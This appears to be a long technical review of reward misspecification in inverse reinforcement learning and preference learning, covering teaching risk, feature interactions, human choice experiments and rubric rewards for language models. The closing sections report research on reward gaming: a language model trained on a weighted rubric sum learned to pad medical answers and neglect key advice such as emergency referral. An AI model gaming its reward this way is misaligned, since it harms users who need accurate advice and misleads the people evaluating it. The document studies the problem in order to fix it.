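The teaching risk is ‖u‖. If the match is only within ε, the gap is less than ε/σ + ‖u‖·D, where D is the largest distance between any two policies' full feature expectations and σ is the smallest factor by which A stretches a vector perpendicular to the lost directions. If the learner has a subset of the original features, σ is 1.

Omitting an interaction means omitting a feature that is the product of two others. The risk in the two standard examples depends on whether absence is coded as −1 or 0. The weights below have not yet been scaled to length one, and they leave out the constant, which adds the same amount to every policy's return.

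| Preference | Coding | Weights on first, second and product | Teaching risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −1 and 1 | ¼, ¼, ¼ | 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 |
| Exactly one | −1 and 1 | 0, 0, −½ | 1 |
| Both | 0 and 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Exactly one | 0 and 1 | 1, 1, −2 | 2/√6 ≈ 0.82 |

"Exactly one" is the riskier preference under the first coding and "both" is under the second, but the coding does not affect the gap in returns. For example, the two routines that include coffee equally often and desk time equally often differ in how often the two coincide. Their average products differ by 2 under the first coding and by ½ under the second. Multiplying these differences by their respective weights, ¼ and 1, gives a gap of ½ under both codings. The teaching risk therefore means little without the distance that it multiplies.

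### A good demonstration that teaches the worst policy

In Haug and colleagues' row of five cells, the rewards rise from −1 to 1 and the learner has a feature only for the middle cell. With γ = 0.9, the best policy has a return of 6.20. Its mirror image matches the demonstrations equally well but has a return of −6.20, the lowest possible. The gap is 12.4, close to the bound of 13.1. A maximum entropy learner would have a return of zero, because its only feature doesn't distinguish left from right and it would treat them alike.

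The expert can limit the damage by demonstrating a worse policy, such as going to the middle cell and then alternating between it and the cell on its right, for a return of 2.09. The only other deterministic policy that matches this demonstration alternates between the middle cell and the cell on its left, for a return of −2.09. This demonstration makes the worst outcome much less bad, but it also greatly reduces the best return.

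Giving the learner a useful extra feature helps more than changing the demonstration. If it also has an indicator for the rightmost cell, the teaching risk only falls from 1 to 0.77, but the loss falls to zero because no other policy visits that cell as often as the best policy does.

Haug and colleagues propose an algorithm that repeatedly adds whichever available feature reduces the teaching risk most. They tested it on 20 by 20 grids with 100 true features and 70 features that the expert could teach. It did significantly better than adding features at random, and nearly as well as a much slower method that simulated the learner's performance with every candidate feature. When the learner's features omit an interaction, adding the product of the interacting features reduces the risk to zero.

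Their experiments also show that the bound is conservative. Performance varied less as the risk fell, but learners with a fairly high risk often did well, especially when γ was large. With little discounting, a learner can do well by finding any region with a high reward, even a distant one.

### When the misfit is harmless

Haug and colleagues prove that if the teaching risk is positive and the set of achievable feature expectations has a smooth boundary, like a ball, then the truly optimal policy is suboptimal under every reward the learner could consider. On a smooth boundary, each point is optimal for only one direction of the weights, so any change in direction moves the optimum. The proof doesn't rule out harmless misfits when the boundary isn't smooth.

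In a finite decision process, the set has corners instead, because every policy's feature expectations are a weighted average of those of the deterministic policies. A corner is optimal for a range of directions. Suppose a robot can choose freely among coffee at the desk, coffee elsewhere, the desk without coffee, and neither. The teaching risk for someone who wants both coffee and the desk is 0.58 under the first coding, but the robot chooses coffee at the desk with any two positive weights, so it loses nothing.

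Even when the achievable set has a smooth boundary, a small teaching risk does little harm if the learner gets the weights on its own features right. If the set is a ball of radius 1 and the learner has some of the original features, the loss is 1 − √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the teaching risk. The loss is 0.18 at a risk of 0.58 and only 0.005 at a risk of 0.1.

A designer can therefore have good reason to use a linear reward that they know is wrong. If the robot will keep choosing from the same options in the same situations, the reward only has to rank the right policy highest, even if it assigns the wrong values to policies the robot will never follow.

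This stops working if the best option disappears. The robot then chooses among the remaining options, and the demonstrations may have done little to determine their order. In the earlier example, the weight on coffee was harmless until the office was locked, which gave the robot a reason to pay for coffee the person did not want.

It also stops working if the mix of situations changes. Suppose the robot's actions don't affect which situations it faces, and its policy loses L(c) in situation c. If the probabilities are p(c) in training and q(c) in use, the average loss changes from Σ p(c)L(c) to Σ q(c)L(c). The new loss is at most the old one multiplied by the largest ratio q(c)/p(c). For the car that always speeds, the share of steps near police rose from 10% to 90%, and the loss also rose ninefold.

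The ratio has no upper limit if a situation never occurred in training. A situation that did occur can still be too rare to notice, because a loss of 100 once in 10,000 steps adds only 0.01 to the average training loss.

*GIFT* (2026), which proposes a way to adapt learned rewards to new settings, describes two failures that a change of setting causes. The reward is misspecified, or it assigns arbitrary or misleading values to states that training did not cover. A reward that omits an interaction can fail even without new states. For example, the road with 90% police and the road with 10% have the same four combinations of speed and police, in different proportions.

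More demonstrations from the same setting don't fix the problem. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses an expert whose behaviour fits a reward close, but not identical, to their true one. With more data, the learner approaches the reward that fits the behaviour, so the difference between the two rewards remains.

### Checking the data

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the maximum entropy model can explain any policy that gives every action a positive probability, if the reward can take any form. A misfit can show up only if the designer restricts the reward, so linear rewards have the advantage that their failures are visible in the data.

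Maximum entropy IRL matches the feature totals whether or not the reward is linear, so a designer has to check something else to detect a misfit.

Fitting the weights separately in different situations is one way to detect the misfit. If the demonstrator chooses with probability proportional to exp(reward), the difference between a feature's weights in two situations equals its interaction with the situation. In the coffee example, the weight on coffee is 2 at the desk and 0 elsewhere, a difference hidden by the single weight of 1.43. For the imperfect driver, the weight on speed is 1 on a clear road and −1 near police.

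This check is less precise when one of the situations is rare. If only 10 of 100 steps are near police, the standard error of the weight on speed is about 0.24 on the clear road and 0.71 near police. The difference of 2 between the weights is then about 2.7 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

Weights can also differ because the person chooses more carefully in one situation than in the other. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that a change in how randomly the expert acts is equivalent to multiplying the whole reward by a constant. Carelessness therefore shrinks all the weights in the same proportion, so it cannot fully explain a change in their signs or ratios.

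Another check is to add the product of two features to the model and see whether it predicts held-out choices better. The table shows how much this helps in the one-step examples, where B is the reward for an outcome the person wants and every other outcome has a reward of 0. The second column gives the geometric mean increase in the probability that the model assigns to each held-out choice. The last column gives the number of held-out choices typically needed before the model with the product assigns the data at least 20 times the probability that the linear model does.

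| Preference | Improvement per choice | Choices for a factor of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one, B = 2 | 39% | 10 |
| Both, B = 2 | 6% | 49 |
| Both, B = 5 | 2% | 140 |

The misfit is harder to detect when the person who wants both chooses their favourite option more consistently, because the evidence comes from the few occasions when they choose something else. A designer could get better evidence by removing the favourite option and observing what the person chooses instead.

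Statisticians often make the same comparison of models. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) studies a model that gives each competitor a score and adds the effects of circumstances such as playing at home. Its simulations compare the correct model, which has two such effects, with models that omit one or both. The paper also proposes a measure of which model ranks the competitors better.

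Searching through many products of features produces false alarms. With 20 features, testing each of the 190 pairs at the usual 5% level would flag nine or ten by chance even if the reward were linear. The improvement should therefore appear in choices that were not used to select the product. It may also come from pooling people with different preferences, in which case adding a product would be the wrong fix.

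### Asking balanced questions

If the designer can ask the person questions, balanced comparisons are more efficient than waiting for the right demonstrations. For the driver, it is enough to ask whether they prefer to drive fast or slow on a clear road, and which they prefer near police.

Real answers are noisy, so the designer needs to repeat the questions. Under a linear reward and the usual exponential rule, a person who picks fast on a clear road with probability P picks slow near police with probability 1 − P. If the designer asks each question 20 times, those two answers should therefore appear about 20 times in total, whatever the weight on speed. The imperfect driver gives each of them 73% of the time, or about 29 times in total, which is nearly three standard deviations above 20.

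A different kind of balanced list tests something more basic, whether the answers fit any single score per option. Suppose the questions form a cycle: a or b, b or c, c or a. Each option appears once on each side, so the list balances whatever the features are. For each question, take the log odds, the logarithm of the probability of the first answer divided by the probability of the second. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), which studies people who attend to only part of what they compare, proves that a single score per option can exactly reproduce the answer probabilities if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every cycle.

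If the cycles sum to zero but other balanced lists do not, a score for each option exists but the features are inadequate, so adding a product may help. If the cycles don't sum to zero, no reward on those options fits exactly, so adding products of their features won't help. This happens in the three-speed example with hidden police.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* also shows that when people's choices fail the cycle test, the usual fitting method returns a compromise that can reverse the ranking they would give on reflection. Passing the test doesn't guarantee that the score matches that ranking either, because someone who prefers concise answers out of habit can make choices that fit a score perfectly, even if they would want something else after thinking about it.

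### Estimating confidence

A robot could also monitor the fit while it learns. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, propose estimating how well any of the available rewards explains what a person does. They express preferences as costs, which a person tries to minimise. The probability of a demonstrated path with feature totals Φ is proportional to

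exp(−β·θ·Φ),

where θ is a weight vector of length one and β is the robot's confidence. Earlier methods usually fix β. Here the robot infers β and θ together. If some θ explains the demonstrations well, high values of β become probable. If none does, the probability spreads out over all the weight vectors at low values of β. The robot can then ignore the input or ask for clarification.

Twelve people guided a robot arm as it moved a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. It considered 19 weight vectors and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and the researchers approximated the set of alternative paths with 1,500 simulated ones. They then tested four cases:

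- The participants kept the cup away from the laptop. In 10 of the 12 demonstrations, the robot inferred the right weights with high confidence.
- They kept the cup away from their own body, for which the robot had no feature. Its confidence was low under every weight vector.
- They again kept the cup away from their body, but stood in a different place. Some of the paths also avoided the laptop, and from one of these the robot concluded with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered.
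- They kept the cup close to the table. Most lowered it gradually, while the feature rewarded lowering it at once, so a single demonstration could be ambiguous. All 12 together identified the right weights.

The third case is the most worrying because the robot was confident and wrong. When it considered all 12 demonstrations together, the ones in which people ignored the laptop lowered its confidence, so the variety in people's paths helped reveal the mistake.

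Bobu and colleagues also adapted the method to physical corrections, where a person pushes the arm while it moves. The robot calculates the smallest push that would have changed its features by the same amount. If the person pushed much harder than that, they were probably trying to change something else, so β is low. In tests with 12 more people, β was significantly higher when the robot had the feature that the person was correcting (p = 0.0017).

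Another 12 people then corrected the robot while it learned. In two tasks they corrected the cup's height above the table, and in two they corrected its angle. The robot had the relevant feature in one task of each kind and lacked it in the other. When the feature was missing, the robot that estimated β ended up significantly closer to the desired feature values than one with a fixed β (p = 0.001). When the feature was present, the two did not differ significantly. Participants also reported less unintended learning when the robot estimated β (p = 0.0046).

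This is good evidence that the robot can avoid learning the wrong lesson from a push. But without a feature for the cup's angle, it could not learn to hold the cup upright. The researchers told participants which objective to teach and showed them the desired path, so the study provides less evidence about people's own preferences.

### Interactions that look like noise

All of these tests involved missing features. Bobu and colleagues warn that if the person wants something outside the robot's set of rewards, the robot may still explain their behaviour fairly well and mistake the misfit for slight noise. An interaction between features can cause the same mistake. In the one-step examples, the confidence is the length of the fitted weight vector.

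For someone who wants both coffee and the desk with a reward of 2, the robot's confidence, β, is 2.03. If the reward is 5, β rises to 6.10. The robot becomes more confident in a linear reward as the person becomes more consistent, although their preference is no closer to linear. For the person who wants exactly one appliance, β is zero, however consistent they are. The robot would correctly learn nothing, but it could not use β alone to distinguish this person from someone pressing buttons at random.

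The driver on the road with 10% police is a more dangerous case. This driver never makes a mistake and has no linear reward, but their confidence value is 2.20. A driver who does have a linear reward, always wants to go fast, and slips 10% of the time gets the same value.

A robot can easily tell these drivers apart by looking at where the apparent mistakes occur. Suppose that ten of 100 steps are near police, and the driver goes slowly on exactly those ten. If the ten slow steps were random slips, the chance that they would all fall near police would be about 1 in 17 trillion. A robot that records only the overall fit discards this information, so it should also check whether poorly explained choices cluster in particular situations.

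The clustering is useful only if the data record the situation. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers experts who had information that the records lack. It adds an unknown factor to each recorded trajectory to represent everything missing, then uses that factor to judge how much information the missing observations might contain. If they might contain only a little, the designer can have more confidence in later uses of the data.

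Bobu and colleagues' method also cannot distinguish a wrong set of rewards from a wrong model of how people choose. If someone makes mistakes that the exponential rule does not describe, β may fall even though the features are adequate. The researchers add that a misfit is harder to detect when the set of rewards is richer, because some reward in the set will usually explain any single demonstration. The robot then needs more varied demonstrations to show that no reward in the set explains them all.

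### From detection to repair

A robot that detects a poor fit still has to find its cause. Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish a missing feature from a learned feature that fails in a new environment. For example, if a vase stood on the laptop during training, the robot may not know which object to avoid once they are apart. The robot should learn a new feature if one is missing and correct the existing feature if it fails.

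When a linear reward omits an interaction, the robot can have accurate features for coffee and the desk and still be unable to combine them. Lourenço and colleagues infer from low confidence that the features must be at fault, but the problem could be the weighted sum. If the robot responds by asking for a new feature, the person would have to teach it the combination as that feature.

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, describe a way to do this kind of teaching. The person guides the robot from states where a feature is strong to states where it is weak, and the robot learns a function whose value falls along each path. Someone could teach "coffee at the desk" by starting with the cup at the desk and moving it away. But they would first have to realise that the robot lacked a feature for the combination.

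*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that tries to detect which features a person has neglected from how much each one varies across demonstrations. A feature the person pays attention to should have similar values each time, while a neglected one should vary widely. The robot compares the variation with simulated examples of both cases, then tells the person which feature they neglected and asks for more demonstrations.

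In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, these explanations increased the normalised reward by 0.021 on average. The reward fell by 0.018 when the robot asked for demonstrations without explanation, and by 0.016 when the robot first showed its current behaviour. The differences were small but statistically significant. The explanation always named the right feature, so the study doesn't test the diagnosis.

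The diagnosis would be wrong for some interactions. A person who wants exactly one appliance on has each on half the time, which is the most a yes-or-no feature can vary. The robot would infer that they had neglected both appliances, although every choice depended on both. More demonstrations would not help, because Merker and colleagues still assume a linear reward.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, replaces the extra demonstrations with choices between two paths. The robot keeps what it has learned about well-taught features, discards what it has learned about neglected ones, and asks the questions it expects to learn most from. In simulations, this increased normalised reward after five questions by an average of 13.0% compared with standard question selection, and by as much as 30.8% in one case. If the diagnosis wrongly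 flagged a well-taught feature as neglected, the robot started with a weight of zero on it and did worse until it had asked enough questions.

The robot can also tell people which feature to focus on. In a study with 12 participants, both the new starting beliefs and this advice significantly improved the learned reward. But the advice could hide an interaction, because when the robot asks people to attend only to the neglected features, it models their answers as depending on nothing else. A driver who considers only speed, as instructed, cannot reveal that their preferred speed depends on the police. Some participants also disliked the restriction, and one said they preferred balancing the features themselves.

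The robot could use the same questions to detect an interaction if it varied the context instead of asking people to ignore it. For example, it could ask people to choose between the same two speeds, once on a clear road and once near police. If their answers differ consistently, the reward needs a term that multiplies speed by police presence.

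## How far do real preferences depart from a weighted sum?

Searching for interactions is worthwhile only if people's preferences contain interactions large enough to matter. Psychologists and market researchers have studied this for decades. They have found that weighted sums predict many human judgements well, but that some simple experiments produce choices no weighted sum can represent.

### Why adding up works

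The classic defence of weighted sums is Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, from 1979. It reviews studies in which people predicted an outcome, such as a student's grades, from a few measurements. A "proper" linear model has weights that best fit past data. An "improper" one gets its weights in some other way, for example by putting the measurements on a common scale and weighting them equally. The table gives the correlation between each kind of prediction and the outcome:

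| Outcome | People's judgement | Random weights with the right signs | Equal weights | Best-fitting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | .28 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | .33 | .51 | .60 | .69 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | .37 | .51 | .60 | .69 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | .19 | .39 | .48 | .54 |
| Value assigned to an ellipse | .84 | .84 | .97 | .97 |

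Equal weights beat human judgement. The exact weights matter little if their signs are right. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated and equally variable, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at .80.

Dawes's condition for this success is that a higher value on each measurement predicts a better outcome whatever the other measurements are. This condition allows the measurements to interact, as in the last row of the table. There, the experimenters gave each ellipse the value ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k are its size, eccentricity and greyness. Every term is a product, yet the plain sum i + j + k has a correlation of .97 with this value.

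To see why, suppose the three measurements are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a, b and c are their distances above ½, the value is

ij + jk + ik = ¾ + (a + b + c) + (ab + bc + ac).

The middle term, a plain sum, accounts for 12/13 (92%) of the variance. If the measurements ran from −½ to ½ instead, the same formula would have no such term, and a weighted sum would explain none of the variance. A larger i always raises the value on the original scale, but on the new scale it does so only when j + k is positive.

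If neither of two yes-or-no features ever changes direction, their interaction is at most twice the smaller main effect. When the four combinations are equally common, main effects then account for at least two thirds of the variance, with coffee at the desk as the worst case. If a person wants n features together and all must be present, main effects account for n/(2ⁿ − 1) of the variance, which falls from 43% for three features to 16% for five and 1% for ten.

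Most of the outcomes in these studies were facts about people, such as grades, so the results are only indirect evidence about preferences. Researchers also fitted linear models to the judges' own predictions, and the models usually predicted the outcome better than the judges did. But random weights with the right signs did about as well as the fitted ones, so the models' success is weak evidence that the judges were adding up the measurements inconsistently, or that they reasoned in any other particular way.

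Conjoint analysis, a method from market research, studies preferences more directly. People choose between products described by several attributes, and the researcher estimates how much each level of each attribute is worth. The manual for *Lighthouse Studio*, Sawtooth Software's program for such studies, reports that main effects tend to capture "the vast majority of variance" in choices. It adds that interactions improve predictions in some less common cases.

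Many studies of this kind could not have found an interaction, though. *The use of discrete choice experiments to inform health workforce policy* reviewed 27 studies of the jobs that health workers prefer. Of these, 24 were designed to estimate only main effects and just one to estimate interactions. Main-effects models are popular partly because estimating interactions requires more questions. The review suggests one possible interaction, that free transport may be worth more in a rural post than in a city. Designs that included interactions were more common in vaccine research, where *Vaccine preferences driving vaccine-decision making of different target groups* found them in 23 of 42 studies.

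### Taxi routes in San Francisco

Choi and Kim compared linear and conjunctive rewards on real behaviour. They used 500 trips by 10 San Francisco taxis, a total of 1,137 miles, on a network of 20,531 road segments. The features described the type of road, its speed limit, its number of lanes, whether it was one-way, and the angle of each turn. Each method predicted the route of held-out trips from the start and the destination:

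| Method | Turns predicted correctly | Distance on the correct roads |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 77.06% | 32.91% |
| Linear, weights from counting feature use | 83.79% | 43.42% |
| Linear, maximum entropy IRL | 80.27% | 42.80% |
| Linear, Bayesian IRL | 84.97% | 46.87% |
| Conjunctive, BNP-FIRL | 86.28% | 48.70% |

The Bayesian linear learner uses the same model of a driver's choices as BNP-FIRL, so the last two rows come closest to isolating the effect of conjunctions. Conjunctions add 1.3 percentage points for turns and 1.8 for distance. The two linear learners differ by more, 4.7 and 4.1 points. The 1.8-point gain is also uncertain, because the two distance figures have standard errors of 0.9 and 0.7.

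Of the nine features BNP-FIRL learned, six are single conditions, such as "hard left turn", and three are conjunctions. One conjunction penalises turns on a highway, except for the soft right turn onto an exit ramp. This is a real interaction, but most of what the method learned about these drivers fits in a weighted sum. Even the best method predicted the correct roads for only about half of the distance. The rest may depend on traffic or local knowledge, which no combination of these features could capture.

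### Choices between sequences

People's choices depart more clearly from a weighted sum when they plan a series of events. In *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, Loewenstein and Prelec (1993) asked 51 museum visitors to imagine their next five Saturday dinners. All would be at home except one at a fancy French restaurant, and the visitors chose whether to have it on the first or the third weekend. Most (88%) chose the third. When the same visitors chose again, with a lobster dinner at a four-star restaurant on the fifth weekend in both plans, only 49% chose the third weekend for the French dinner.

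The two majority choices form a balanced list, because the chosen plans and the rejected plans contain the same dinners in total: a French dinner on the first weekend, another on the third and a lobster dinner on the fifth. No sum of values for dated dinners can therefore fit both choices, and at least 39% of the visitors must have made both. Random mistakes are a poor explanation, because if each visitor followed such a sum with the usual exponential rule, their probability of choosing the third weekend would be the same in both questions, whereas the majority switched.

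This is a dependence on history, because the value of one dinner depends on the rest of the sequence. Loewenstein and Prelec model it as a wish for things to improve, combined with a wish to spread good events evenly. Let uₜ be the value of weekend t out of n, and let dₜ be the value that an even spread would have delivered by then, minus the value actually received. The sequence is worth

Σuₜ + βΣdₜ + σΣ|dₜ|,

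where a positive β rewards improvement and a negative σ penalises uneven spreading. Take a three-weekend version with values of 0 for home, 1 for French and 2 for lobster, and set β = 0.1 and σ = −0.2. With no lobster, the French dinner is better on the second weekend (0.87) than on the first (0.70). With lobster on the third weekend, it is better on the first (2.90) than on the second (2.80).

It is harder to tell whether such choices reveal a preference or an error. People may enjoy looking forward to a treat, and that enjoyment is part of what they are choosing. But the way the choice is described also affects what they choose. Among 82 students who preferred the French restaurant to a Greek one, 80% wanted the French dinner in one month rather than two. When they had to schedule both dinners, 57% put the French one second. The same pattern appeared when "dinner at home" replaced the Greek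 dinner. Most people eat at home on most nights anyway, so mentioning it is only a reminder, which should not change a settled preference. The lobster dinner is better evidence of a preference because it adds a real event.

People also care less about order when events are far apart. Visitors who had to spend one weekend with an irritating aunt and another with friends put the aunt first 90% of the time if the weekends were consecutive, but only 52% of the time if they were 26 weeks apart.

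The choices people made in a 1993 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues are more likely to be an error. Participants held one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds, while the water warmed slightly but remained unpleasant. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, so a robot that learned from their choices would add 30 seconds of pain. Their preference also depends on history, since any reward that is negative at every painful moment favours the shorter trial. The usual explanation is that people remember the worst moment and the end but give little weight to duration.

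### Choices that depend on the options

A choice can also depend on which other options are available. Loewenstein and Prelec asked 101 museum visitors when they would use two coupons for fancy dinners. The median delay before the second dinner was 8 weeks with no time limit and 26 weeks with a two-year limit. A time limit only removes options, so it should not make people wait longer. The researchers suggest the limit changed the period over which people tried to spread the dinners.

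In a 1982 experiment, Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto added a third option that was clearly worse than one of the two existing options but not the other. Hardly anyone chose the new option, but more people chose the option that was clearly better than it. Their preferences depended on which options were available, which is a different problem from an interaction between features. No fixed score for each option can reproduce this effect, so neither a product of features nor a neural network that scores options one at a time would help.

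These choices look more like errors than preferences, because the outcomes are the same whichever other options are available. Responding to an added option is reasonable when it provides information, as it sometimes does, for example about the quality of a restaurant. By contrast, the twelve people who taught a robot how a stove's heat should affect its distance could state their rules in words, which is better evidence of a real preference.

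### Scoring answers against a rubric

Weighted sums have a newer use in training language models. For questions with no single correct answer, developers write a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good answer. Another language model checks the answer against each criterion, and its verdicts determine the reward for reinforcement learning. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a weighted sum, in which the reward is the total weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

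Under the instructions for writing medical rubrics, an answer that misses an essential criterion is invalid, and optional criteria cover helpful style or extra depth. In the weighted sum, an essential criterion has a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3 and avoiding a common mistake 0.9. Four optional criteria therefore earn 1.2, more than enough to make up for a missing essential one.

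One of the paper's rubrics concerns a patient with dangerously acidic blood. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. A formula gives 780 units (milliequivalents), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 to avoid overcorrection. Suppose one answer explains everything well but recommends 600, and another briefly gives the correct dose:

| Criterion | Weight | Thorough answer, wrong dose | Brief answer, right dose |
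|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the correct formula | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why to correct only partly | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Shows the calculation | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Uses all the patient's data | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Avoids the overcorrection mistake | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Share of total weight | 5.3 | 81% | 68% |

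The answer with the wrong dose gets the higher weighted sum. Larger weights on the essential criteria could correct the order: if each had a weight of 3.4, more than all the non-essential criteria together, the answer with the wrong dose would score 66% and the other 83%. But the answer with the wrong dose would still receive two thirds of the full reward, so a model that could not work out the dose would still gain reward by improving everything else.

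Gunjal and colleagues also tested a judge that reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10. This did best overall, while the weighted sum offered more control but could be brittle. In a result similar to Dawes's with equal weights, a model trained with rubrics without importance labels scored 38.8% on a medical benchmark, compared with 37.2% with the labels. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, so the other criteria were useful too.

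### What training does to a weighted sum

Dawes's models ranked students who had already applied, whereas training pushes a language model towards whatever answers score well, which can include those where the weighted sum and the real preference disagree. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured this effect by training a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics. It evaluated the model on "coverage", the kind of detailed criteria used in training, and on "appropriateness", a held-out set of physicians' criteria that includes whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

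| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall judgement of the same criteria | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Training on the sum raised coverage but more than halved appropriateness. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. The researchers could see the incentive before training, when they edited the original model's answers to 300 medical questions. Deleting the key advice lowered the score by 0.9 points on average, while naming an extra item without analysing it raised it by 7.3.

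Grouping criteria changes how much reward the model gains from improving on each one. Suppose a group has three equally weighted criteria. The model meets each of two easy ones 90% of the time and the third, making the key decision correctly, 20% of the time, all independently. Under a sum, a one-percentage-point improvement on any criterion adds the same expected reward. If the group counts only when all three criteria are met, a one-point improvement on the key decision adds 0.81% of the group's weight (0.9 × 0.9 × 1%), while the same improvement on an easy criterion adds 0.18% (0.9 × 0.2 × 1%).

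This is good evidence for a conjunctive preference, and a deliberate one, since physicians wrote the held-out criteria. But aggregation explains only part of the damage, because neither grouping the original criteria nor judging them as a whole recovered half of the loss. The judges were also language models, not physicians. In writing tasks, the weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16.0 points, so adding up criteria does not always cause this problem.

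### Vetoes and softer rules

A veto is the simplest way to stop other criteria from compensating for a serious failure. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the ordinary reward by 0 if an answer breaks any hard constraint and by 1 otherwise. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) combines vetoes with terms for interactions between pairs of criteria and diminishing returns for doing very well on one criterion. Its model's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 65.29 to 70.50. But training also involved more than 10,000 rubrics, careful data selection and several stages, so this gain does not show how much the vetoes or interactions helped.

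A strict rule can do worse than a sum if the judge makes mistakes. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, consider criteria that should count only if another criterion is met. For example, an answer should get little credit for using evidence if its facts are wrong. On a medical benchmark, a model trained with a plain sum scored 56.7, and one trained with a strict rule that removed the dependent credit entirely scored 54.6. The paper's softer rule, which reduces the credit according to how likely the prerequisite is to be met, scored 62.9.

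Suppose the judge scores the use of evidence at 0.9 but thinks there is a 50% chance that the facts are right. A softer rule that keeps a fifth of the credit when the facts are wrong gives 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.54. A sum gives 0.9, and a hard rule gives either 0.9 or 0, depending on which side of a threshold the judge's estimate falls. The softer rule can make credit for evidence depend on the facts without letting one uncertain verdict decide the score, but someone has to identify which criteria depend on which.

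Some problems with weighted sums arise even when criteria don't interact. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that equally weighted criteria can have unequal effects even when the judge is right. If satisfying one criterion raises the judge's score from 0.1 to 0.9 and satisfying another raises it from 0.4 to 0.6, the first counts four times as much. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, instead treat the verdicts as evidence about a single underlying quality and learn how informative each criterion is. Their method assumes that satisfying any criterion always indicates higher quality. This assumption is close to Dawes's condition and would fail for a criterion that improves some answers and harms others, such as one that rewards extra detail even when the user needs urgent advice.
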